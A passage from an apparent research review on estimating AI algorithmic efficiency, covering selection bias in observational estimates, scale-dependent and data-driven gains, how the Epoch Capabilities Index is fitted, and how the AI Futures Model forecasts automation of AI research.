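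The price of running published models provides a partial check on estimates of training efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate based on the cost of running openly available models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, this cost fell by a factor of 3.2 a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). The paper treats the agreement between this rate and the 2024 pre-training rate as a reason to pool the two. But a model that is cheap to run isn't necessarily cheap to train, and developers often use extra training compute to improve small models, so the agreement is weak evidence against the higher training estimates.

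Ho's best guess in the 2026 review, which he describes as a personal judgement, is an efficiency gain of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This counts all training compute, including post-training. One of his reasons for believing that progress is rapid is that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. That comparison suggests a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

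The width of that interval greatly affects a forecast. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year. If software adds a factor of 10 a year, effective compute grows 50-fold a year, and covering the 12 OOMs of Cotra's model takes about seven years. It takes 12 years at the bottom of Ho's interval and five at the top, even if compute and the threshold are known perfectly.

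### Unequal software across laboratories

The 2024 equation assumes that software quality depends only on the date, so every laboratory has equally good methods at any given moment. This assumption is certainly false, and Whitfill (2025) shows in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the resulting error needn't average out.

To keep the argument simple, Whitfill ignores model size and the floor under the loss. Taking logarithms of what remains gives

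ln L = ln B − β·ln D − β′(Y − Y₀) − β·ε

where ε is the amount by which a laboratory's software is better or worse than the average for its date. Researchers can't observe ε, so the fitted equation omits it. That would do no harm if ε were unrelated to the amount of data. But laboratories choose how much data and compute to use after they have seen how well their methods work.

If laboratories with better methods train on less data, perhaps because they can beat their competitors without more, large datasets will tend to go with worse methods. The fit will then understate how much data helps, so the estimate of β will be too low. Since the rate of progress is β′/β, progress will look too fast. If the best laboratories instead have the largest datasets, β will be overestimated and progress will look too slow. Whitfill finds both possibilities plausible and doesn't claim to know which is right.

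Experiments give a sense of how large the error could be. When researchers hold the training method fixed and vary only the scale, ε can't bias the estimate of β, which Whitfill puts at around 0.37. The 2024 paper's estimate was around 0.04. If selection explains the whole gap, the paper overstated the growth rate by a factor of about nine, or seven using the value of 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues first published. Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, since the studies differ in many other ways, and the 2024 paper attributes the gap to the sizes of the models in its data. Ho nevertheless described the criticism as potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own work.

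The factor of nine applies to the growth rate, not to the yearly multiple of three. It lengthens the halving time from 8.4 months to 6.3 years, a gain of about 12% a year. That seems too slow. At that rate, the required compute would have fallen by less than half over the five years between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, and the actual difference between the two models is far larger. Better data and post-training could explain part of the difference, so we can't infer the rate for pre-training algorithms from this comparison. But it does make the extreme correction hard to accept for software progress as a whole.

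Whitfill also ran simulations with the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between software quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ.

Later evidence suggests that developers differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates improvements that all developers share from those specific to particular companies. Shared improvements raised compute efficiency by a factor of 7.5 over the study period. Developer-specific methods produced differences of up to 61-fold in the compute needed for the same capability. If that is right, a change in which companies appear in a dataset could look like several years of progress, or hide progress that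 did occur.

Estimating k within a family of models avoids part of this problem, because a single developer used a single recipe, but the result then rests on only 12 models from one company. Whitfill would prefer experiments in which researchers set the method and the compute themselves. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that growth in compute may itself account for much of the progress that earlier studies attributed to the passage of time.

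### The disappearing compute data

More data would help with most of these problems, but less is now available for the most important models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record for 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Of these, 35 were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, and 27 were closed. Every open-weight system had a compute estimate, but 19 of the closed systems had none, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample.

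The gap gets worse when a forecaster wants to relate compute to a measure of practical ability. METR's time horizon was available for 26 systems, all closed. Only seven systems in the whole sample had both a time horizon and a compute estimate. Costa fits a line to these seven points but declines to treat it as a stable law.

Costa worked alone and chose the systems for the analysis he had hoped to carry out, so the percentages describe his sample, not the industry. The pattern is still informative because the figures aren't missing at random. Whether the public can estimate a model's compute depends on who made it, when, and whether they released its parameters. Dropping the models with missing figures leaves a researcher mainly with open-weight models and older closed ones.

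Missing compute figures can distort the estimates in ways that are hard to correct. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level of capability earlier and may well have used less compute, but Scher had no reliable compute figure for it. Grok 3 therefore became the starting point of its line, which made the later fall in compute look steeper. In other cases, the missing model could be an efficient one that would have made the fall steeper. For 2026, a study that needs compute figures has to rely largely on open-weight models, many of which are catching up with capabilities that closed models reached first.

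## Efficiency gains that depend on scale and on data

The formula E = g × C rests on the assumption that a better method shifts the line on the graph of capability against training compute sideways, without changing its slope. But a better method could also make the line steeper. The gap between the old and new lines would then widen as compute grows, so the gain might be twofold for a small model and a thousandfold for a large one. Measured efficiency would keep rising as developers scaled up, even if nobody invented anything new.

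A scaling law shows what this depends on. Suppose that the reference method's loss, measured above its floor, falls as a·C^(−p) and the newer method's as b·C^(−q). The reference method matches the newer one when it uses compute E such that

a·E^(−p) = b·C^(−q)

so the efficiency gain, g = E / C, is

g = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

If the exponents p and q are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger than p, the gain grows as a power of compute.

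### Experiments with old and new designs

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most components made little difference. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal signals in a stable range reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters by 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44. Changes to the schedule of training steps improved efficiency by less than 5%.

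The gains were even smaller in combination. Based on the product of the separate estimates for four components, a transformer with all the modern versions should be 3.55 times as efficient as one with all the old versions, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient when measured. The researchers suspect that an old component works worse in a modern network than it did among the parts it was designed for. Even when they included published estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better data, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at this scale.

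They then varied the scale, training transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, the usual design for language models before the transformer) of up to 11 million. To match the loss a transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To match the loss a transformer reaches with about 3×10¹⁶ FLOP, it needed 29 times as much. (These figures come from the paper's November 2026 revision. The first version, from 2025, gave 6.3 and 26.) The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. With these exponents, the formula above gives a gain that rises with compute to the power 0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. The modern and old-fashioned transformers, by contrast, improved with scale at nearly the same rate.

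The second large gain came from dividing compute differently between parameters and data. Scaling laws published in 2020 had led developers to put too much of any extra compute into parameters and too little into data. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022 by recommending that the two grow together. Gundlach and colleagues used both sets of scaling laws to calculate the gain, which stays below tenfold for much of the range up to 10²⁴ FLOP but grows with compute at large scales.

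The researchers now estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year, by extrapolating to 1.3×10²² FLOP, which they take as the compute frontier of 2023. The move to transformers and the rebalancing of parameters and data account for 88% of this gain, measured in orders of magnitude. The other changes they considered contribute a combined factor of less than three. In the first version, they had estimated a total gain of 6,930-fold by 2023, or 2.23-fold a year, and 21,400-fold by 2025, when they took the compute frontier to be close to 10²³ FLOP.

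### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so these totals extend the fitted lines by five orders of magnitude or more. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic. A small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the total. With the fitted values, the gain grows about 87-fold over five orders of magnitude. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.075 instead of 0.067, the gain would grow only 16-fold. The revised paper's sensitivity tests give totals between 485 and 35,860.

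The exponents also depend on how well the researchers tuned each network. The best training settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters, change as a network grows. Gundlach and colleagues tuned both designs equally, but found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or change the slopes.

Research on optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters, provides some evidence that efficiency gains can depend on scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers and found that the advantage of the best over the standard choice shrank with model size, to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that three newer optimizers kept their advantage up to 1.4 billion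 parameters when researchers adjusted the settings correctly for each size. With a less suitable adjustment, the advantage of one of them, Muon, fell below 1.1-fold, so at least part of the apparent effect of scale came from tuning.

The sideways shift may describe improvements in optimizers well. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) found that fitting a separate scaling law for each optimizer gave unreliable estimates. The estimates were much more stable with a law that uses the same exponents for all optimizers and multiplies the useful amount of parameters and data by constants specific to each one. This doesn't prove that the exponents are equal, since a law with fewer free constants is easier to fit, but it makes equal exponents a reasonable default for optimizers.

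Gains from network design, by contrast, seem to depend on scale, and the LSTM comparison isn't the only evidence. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many specialised sub-networks, so the model can have far more parameters than it uses for each token. Gundlach and colleagues counted this as a constant gain of at most twofold. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models and found that the gain over ordinary "dense" models grows as a power of compute, to more than sevenfold at 10²² FLOP for the best designs. They checked this prediction by training a mixture-of-experts model that used 0.85 billion parameters per token and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute. This comparison confirms the size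 of the gain at one scale, but the evidence that the gain grows with compute comes from the smaller runs.

The rate of 2.1-fold a year is still well below most of the observational estimates. The choice of frontier may explain part of the gap. The paper takes its compute figures from a trend through notable models, but the largest runs of 2023 used closer to 10²⁵ FLOP. Extending the fitted exponents that far would multiply the total gain by about 13 and raise the annual rate to roughly 2.6, but this would require an even longer extrapolation.

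The experiments also leave out post-training, and every network in them learned from the same web text and was measured by its error in predicting such text. A developer who finds better examples of mathematics or programming may improve a model's answers a great deal without changing that error much. We therefore can't use the experiments to work out how much of the gain on benchmarks came from better data.

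### The case for better data

Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but the two algorithms don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 even though he considers their architectures and training set-ups practically identical. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 learned from a larger collection that included a lot of synthetic data (text written by other models) aimed at the mathematics, coding and knowledge questions that researchers use to test models. Microsoft's Phi models,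 which did well for their size after training on carefully prepared text, also support his argument. Millidge also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply AI companies with data from human experts, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

Developers' spending on data shows that they value it, but doesn't show how much compute the data saves. The Qwen3 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality either, because the newer model had more data as well as better data. Millidge says that he offers no detailed evidence and is arguing from experience in the field.

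Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. For example, the 2025 estimate of sixfold progress a year, based on model families, left out models known to be distilled. This is evidence against the idea that copying from stronger models explains nearly all the progress. It is weaker evidence against Millidge's broader claim, because outsiders can't always tell which models learned from synthetic text, and the exclusions don't remove gains from better filtering or from examples that experts wrote. Epoch AI concludes that data and scale both matter, and that neither clearly accounts for the whole gain. It also notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that need scale to work well.

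Millidge proposed a direct test: train old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment close to this. It trained models on combinations of published recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2's recipe, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data raised efficiency 12-fold, while six years of better recipes raised it 3.7-fold.

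The gains from data and recipe did not multiply. Separately they were 12-fold and 3.7-fold, which would multiply to about 44-fold, but together they came to 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. However, in a grid of runs at about 3×10¹⁸ FLOP, adding a separate effect for data and for recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. The effects of two improvements on scores can therefore be roughly additive even when their compute multipliers do not multiply.

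The result supports Millidge for only one kind of data improvement, the selection of web text, since most of the collections were different selections from the same web crawl and the experiment didn't test synthetic or expert-written text. The result also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, a later collection that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the 2019 collection, probably because the tests contained little of that material. The balance could also change at larger scales, because many improvements in network design keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that doesn't show up in small runs.

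The benefit of data filtering may shrink with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) trained models on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions of that sample. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough compute, because larger models could extract something useful from poor text and ignore the rest. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the sample, so training on that version repeated the same text many times.

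An extrapolation from samples of up to 10 billion tokens predicts that a 240-trillion-token version of the archive could beat one standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is far beyond the largest training runs to date, so filtering still helps. But filtering gains measured on small models, including part of the 12-fold figure, may overstate the gains for large models.

### When software and compute no longer separate

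If the gain depends on compute, the formula becomes E = g(C, t) × C, where t is the date. A forecaster can then no longer project software and compute independently and multiply the results. Suppose that each tenfold rise in compute doubles the efficiency gain, and that over some period compute grows tenfold while new inventions contribute another factor of two. A researcher who assumes a sideways shift will report a fourfold gain from software. If compute then stops growing and researchers keep inventing at the same pace, the next period brings only a twofold gain, because the other factor of two came from the growth in compute.

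Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies this reasoning to the first version of Gundlach's figures. The 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 corresponds to a doubling about every 7 months. Had training runs stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same inventions would have produced a 155-fold gain, or a doubling about every 13 months, with nearly all of it coming from the switch to transformers. The revised version has lower totals, and the calculation leaves out most improvements in data. It is therefore stronger evidence that fixed compute would have slowed this kind of progress than that it would have halved its speed.

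As with a new training paradigm, the measured growth rate here depends on the reference method. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in how much compute they use. The efficiency gain grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at twofold when measured against dense transformers. If Tian and colleagues are right that the mixture-of-experts gain rises with compute, the growth rate against dense transformers should be above zero, but the two rates would still differ.

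*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to make use of them. If AI systems took over AI research and suddenly produced much better algorithms, capability would rise to the limit set by the available compute, then stop rising until there was more hardware. In the usual model, which multiplies the quality of algorithms by training compute, a large enough jump in either can raise capability to any level.

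How close reality comes to this depends on methods that nobody has invented yet. Forethought argues that if compute stops growing, the dependence of efficiency gains on scale could mean either less or more progress than one would otherwise expect. Past progress at fixed compute was slower than the headline rates suggest, which is a reason to expect less. But each increase in scale may make previously useless methods work, so researchers who stopped at 10³² FLOP might have far more left to discover than the record at 10¹⁸ FLOP would indicate. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may be one such method, since a model has to succeed occasionally before training can reinforce its successes. Forethought thinks the method's benefits probably grow with scale, but knows of no study that has measured how its efficiency gain changes with compute.

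## How a general capability index is built

To measure an efficiency gain over several years, researchers need a test that suits both older and newer models, but few tests stay useful for that long. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which contains competition problems. Less than two and a half years later, GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME. It scored 25% on the much harder FrontierMath, so FrontierMath could still distinguish GPT-5 from better models.

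Researchers also rarely test all models on the same benchmarks, because they have little reason to run an old model on a new test it is sure to fail, or a new model on an old test it is sure to pass. In Epoch AI's data for these three benchmarks, the smallest Llama 2 model has a score only for GSM8K (17%), and GPT-5 has scores only for the other two. A score of 17% on one test can't be compared directly with 25% on another. But GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1-8B have scores for both GSM8K and the competition problems, and comparing each model's two scores shows how much harder the competition problems are. A capability index uses many such overlaps to put all the models on one scale.

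### Comparing students who sat different exams

Examiners have long had the same problem. Suppose Ann scores 60% on a hard exam and Ben scores 85% on an easy one. We can't tell who is the better student until we know how much harder Ann's exam was. Carl sat both exams and scored 40% on the hard one and 80% on the easy one. His results suggest the gap in difficulty is large, perhaps large enough to put Ann ahead of Ben.

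Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that makes this reasoning exact. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together, on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index treats AI models as the students and benchmarks as the exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

expected score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, which Epoch AI publishes as the model's ECI. (C stood for training compute in earlier sections.) D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

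Rearranging the equation gives the capability that a score s implies:

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

Carl's scores let us compare Ann and Ben, if we take the slope of both exams as 1. His 80% puts him 1.39 units above the difficulty of the easy exam, and his 40% puts him 0.41 below that of the hard one, so the hard exam is 1.79 units harder. Ann's 60% puts her 0.41 above the hard exam and therefore 2.20 above the easy one. Ben is only 1.73 above the easy one, so Ann is the stronger student. The equation predicts that she would score 90% on Ben's exam.

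This conclusion depends entirely on Carl. If he was ill on the day of the hard exam, we have overestimated its difficulty and Ann's ability. If many students had sat both exams, such accidents would tend to cancel out. Likewise, an index is more reliable when many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues, whose 2025 *Rosetta Stone* paper developed the method behind ECI, chose the S-shaped curve for its simplicity. They assumed that a score rises roughly in proportion to capability, except where a test is too easy or too hard to show a difference. The curve is an approximation. It runs from 0% to 100%, but guessing on a test with four options per question scores about 25%, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. The researchers also assumed that one number can describe a model's capability, which they acknowledged is not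 strictly true.

### Steep and shallow benchmarks

Two benchmarks can be equally difficult overall and still give very different information. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual datasets, and ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles. Both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
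|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

For instance, a model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty of WeirdML. Multiplying this difference by the slope gives 0.37, and σ(0.37) is 59%.

The slope reflects how much a benchmark's problems vary in difficulty. If all the problems are about equally hard, a model that can solve one can probably solve most of the others, so scores rise steeply over a narrow range of capability. A benchmark with both easy and very hard problems has a shallower slope and stays useful for longer.

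Benchmarks with steep curves locate a model more precisely within their range. If a model's score rises from 60% to 65%, its implied ECI rises by 2.7 points on WeirdML but only 1.0 on ARC-AGI, so a five-point error in the score distorts the estimate less on ARC-AGI. This advantage disappears near the ends of the curve. Going from 49% to 51% on ARC-AGI corresponds to 0.4 ECI points, while going from 97% to 99% corresponds to more than 5. Two lucky answers in a hundred could therefore greatly raise the estimated ECI of a model that has almost saturated the test.

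A model's ECI depends most on the benchmarks that separate models of about its level, so it is not an average of its scores. Each benchmark's influence comes from fitting the results, not from weights set by hand. People do choose which benchmarks to include, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists the aims as diversity, economic value, wide use and room for scores to rise. Results must also lie on a scale from 0 to 1, which rules out rankings based on head-to-head contests. A highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it excels in its own field.

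### The original fit

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores there would have been if every model had taken every test. To make sure the models overlapped enough, they left out any with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The remaining models had an average of 7.4 scores each.

From these scores they estimated one capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. They used least squares, in which a computer starts with rough values, predicts every score, and adjusts the values until the sum of the squared errors is as small as possible. They added a small penalty for extreme values, which helps when a model or benchmark has few results. The calculation takes a few seconds.

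The difficulty of the newest benchmarks was hard to estimate because most models had scored close to zero on them, and such scores hardly indicate how far a test is beyond the models. Ho and colleagues thought their estimates for these tests were probably somewhat too high. They calculated error bars by moving one value at a time until the total error grew by 5%. The choice of 5% was a convention, so the bars had no stated probability of containing the true value.

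The scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers. Developers may publish only their models' best results. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by also using its own tests and leaderboards that report all results, good or bad. But independent tests don't correct for tuning to the benchmarks. Epoch AI has seen some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the best closed ones than they are.

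The calculation uses neither training compute nor release date, so the index could in principle show that newer or larger models were no better than older or smaller ones. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose roughly in a straight line over time. Because they had not built this into the method, the trend is evidence about AI progress, and other researchers can compare the scores with compute without circular reasoning. Compute did indirectly influence the shape of the equation, because the researchers partly justified its S-shaped curve by pointing out that benchmark scores tend to follow such a curve as compute grows.

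Computation at run time affects the scores, and Epoch AI tests some models at several settings. In an early edition of the index, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 when allowed up to 32,000 tokens for it. Training compute was the same for both scores, despite the 4.4-point difference, because they came from a single trained model.

### Why two models fix the scale

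The scores alone can't determine where zero is on the scale or how large a point is. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because the equation uses only the difference between the two. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. For a model with a capability of 150 on the WeirdML benchmark, the original numbers give 0.08 × (150 − 145.4), and the rescaled ones give 0.04 × (300 − 290.8). Both equal 0.368, which gives an expected score of 59%.

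Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For ECI, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The conversion from any other version of the scale is

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

This is an affine map, which multiplies by one constant and adds another, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. On the *Rosetta Stone* paper's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so one unit equals about 23.8 ECI points. The table shows the converted scores of other models in the paper alongside their scores in the early edition of ECI.

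| Model | Score in the *Rosetta Stone* paper | Converted to the ECI scale | Score in the early edition of ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 120.2 | 119.9 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 125.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130.0 | 130.0 |
| o1 (high setting) | 2.28 | 141.2 | 140.7 |
| o3 (high setting) | 2.51 | 146.7 | 144.3 |
| GPT-5 (high setting) | 2.65 | 150.0 | 149.6 |

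Most of the figures agree to within a point. They don't match exactly because the early edition used fewer scores (1,123, from 147 models) and took GPT-5's medium setting as its anchor. The 2.4-point difference for o3 suggests how much a change of data can matter.

Ratios of scores have no meaning on such a scale. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the ECI, but 46% higher on the paper's scale. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. On each, the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. So a growth rate in points a year means little without the anchors, but a statement that growth has doubled doesn't depend on them. The anchors don't establish whether equal gaps represent equal amounts of progress.

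METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's own version of ECI. According to *Epoch AI*, an independent reference page about the institute, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results link the internal data to the public data, so scores on Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's are not directly comparable. METR's estimate doesn't require the two scales to match, but it could depend on which benchmarks Anthropic chose.

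### The Bayesian method

On 4 November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI announced a new way to calculate the index. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, it gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. The new method keeps the same equation for the expected score but replaces least squares with Bayesian statistics. Least squares finds the single set of values that best fits the scores, while a Bayesian method starts with a range of possible values and uses the scores to calculate how plausible each combination is.

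To do this, it needs an assumption about how far actual scores stray from expected ones. Epoch AI uses the beta distribution, a family of curves that covers only values between 0 and 1, as benchmark scores do. If μ is the expected score and s_b is the noise of benchmark b, the spread of actual scores has a standard deviation of

2 s_b √(μ(1 − μ))

The standard deviation is s_b at an expected score of 50% and shrinks towards either end of the scale. If s_b is 0.10, for example, the standard deviation is ten percentage points at an expected score of 50% but about four at 95%. A result five points away from the prediction is therefore unremarkable in the middle of the scale and more informative near the top, but plain least squares treats the two errors as equal.

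The method estimates s_b separately for each benchmark. If strong models often do badly on a benchmark while weak ones do well, the fit treats that benchmark as noisy and gives its results less influence. The beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first changes 0 to 0.001 and 1 to 0.999.

Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9 after conversion to a common scale. GPT-4's 92% on GSM8K and 1% on the competition problems would not count towards the four, since the first shows only that the model is well above the test's level and the second only that it is well below. Once a model qualifies, all its scores enter the calculation, including the extreme ones.

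The computer then draws thousands of plausible combinations of capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels, and converts each to the ECI scale using the two anchors. An AI model's published ECI is the average of its values across the draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, the AI model's capability has a 90% probability of lying within that interval.

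Each draw contains a score for every model, so a researcher can count how often one model scores higher than another. This is better than checking whether their intervals overlap. If two models took mostly the same tests, uncertainty about how hard those tests are moves both scores up or down together, so their intervals may overlap heavily even when one model is clearly better.

The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no intervals because every draw puts them at exactly 130 and 150. Their capabilities are still uncertain, and that uncertainty passes into the other models' scores, with more effect on models far from both anchors. For example, a model estimated to be as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have an ECI of 170. If the gap between the anchors turns out to be 10% larger than estimated, and the model's distance above GPT-5 stays the same on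 the underlying scale, its ECI falls to 168.2.

### Revised scores and the current leaders

The fit uses all the data at once, so new results for one model can change the scores of others. For example, if a new model does unexpectedly badly on a benchmark, the benchmark's estimated difficulty rises, and every model that did well on it gains a little without being retested.

Published scores underwent such revisions even before the Bayesian method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with a 90% interval of 151.54 to 158.38. By September 2026, Epoch AI put the score at 153.06, with an interval of 151.28 to 155.05. The score fell by less than a point, and the interval shrank by almost half.

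Other changes were larger. The early edition gave o3 scores of 144.1 and 144.3 at two settings, while the September table gives a single score of 147.1, with an interval of 145.3 to 148.5 that excludes both earlier scores. Part of the rise may come from the way Epoch AI combined results from different settings. OpenAI's o1-mini hardly changed, from 136.8 at its high setting to 136.6. The gap between o1-mini and o3, which came out seven months apart, therefore widened from 7.4 points to 10.4. A growth rate calculated from these two models would be 40% higher with the newer figures. Scores from different editions of the index shouldn't go into the same trend line.

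As of 17 November 2026, the two highest-scoring models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Scores near the top of the index need particular caution because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure how far a new leader has moved ahead. GPT-5.3 Codex, a record-holder earlier in 2026, scored 156.2 in the September table, with an interval of 153.7 to 159.7. The interval extends further above the score than below it, as expected when a model has done well on most of the available tests. Its width of about six points equals roughly five months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

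## Replacing effective compute with an index in a forecasting model

ECI scores models that already exist. A forecasting model also has to account for where the next gains will come from. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), uses effective compute to do this. It simulates a leading AI company and estimates how much AI will automate and speed up the company's research on AI software.

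The group could have extended a trend by calendar date, as METR did with its time horizon. It decided against this because investment, chip production and research staff can't keep growing at recent rates, which would bend the trend downwards, while AI that speeds up research would bend it upwards. Eli Lifland, one of the developers, explains on the AI risk podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) that the group instead plots capability against the logarithm of effective compute. If chips run short, the company moves along that axis more slowly, but the relationship between effective compute and capability stays the same.

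### How the AI Futures Model works

The simulated company divides its chips in fixed shares between training, experiments and running AI coders. The model adds the AI coders' work to the human engineers' work on each task. Fast work on some tasks only partly makes up for slow work on others, and adding coders in parallel has diminishing returns. By default, 100 times as much coding labour counts as only ten times as much.

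Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company can run. Each limits the other, since instant coding is of little use when no chips are free to test the code. By Lifland's recollection, even unlimited coding labour speeds up research only about 15-fold in the model. The model then multiplies the number of experiments by "research taste", which is skill at choosing and interpreting them. The product is research effort, R, and it raises the efficiency gain, g:

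growth rate of g = R / g^β

The constant β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a company whose software has become ten times as efficient needs ten times the research effort to keep improving it by the same percentage each year. The group's April 2025 model left this out, so AI that doubled the speed of research would double the rate of software progress indefinitely. Correcting this and lowering the estimates of how much early AI systems help moved the forecast date for full coding automation about two years later.

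Effective compute, E = g × C, in turn determines how much of the research AI can do. The share of coding tasks that AI can perform follows an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of E rises, and AI's research taste also improves with E. This creates a loop in which more effective compute increases research effort, which raises g and so increases effective compute further. At first the loop works mainly through automated coding. Once AI can replace all the company's coders, improvements in research taste matter more, until AI matches the best human researchers and continues the research without them.

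The loop speeds up without extra chips if each tenfold rise in g improves research taste enough to raise research effort by more than β orders of magnitude. Otherwise, the growing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the improvement. Lifland's December 2025 estimates gave a 38% chance that the loop would speed up this way.

The group acknowledges that many of these settings are guesses. Lifland says the group sets β by starting the simulation in the early or mid-2010s and matching the progress since then. The uncertain estimates of past efficiency gains therefore affect the equation that drives the forecast.

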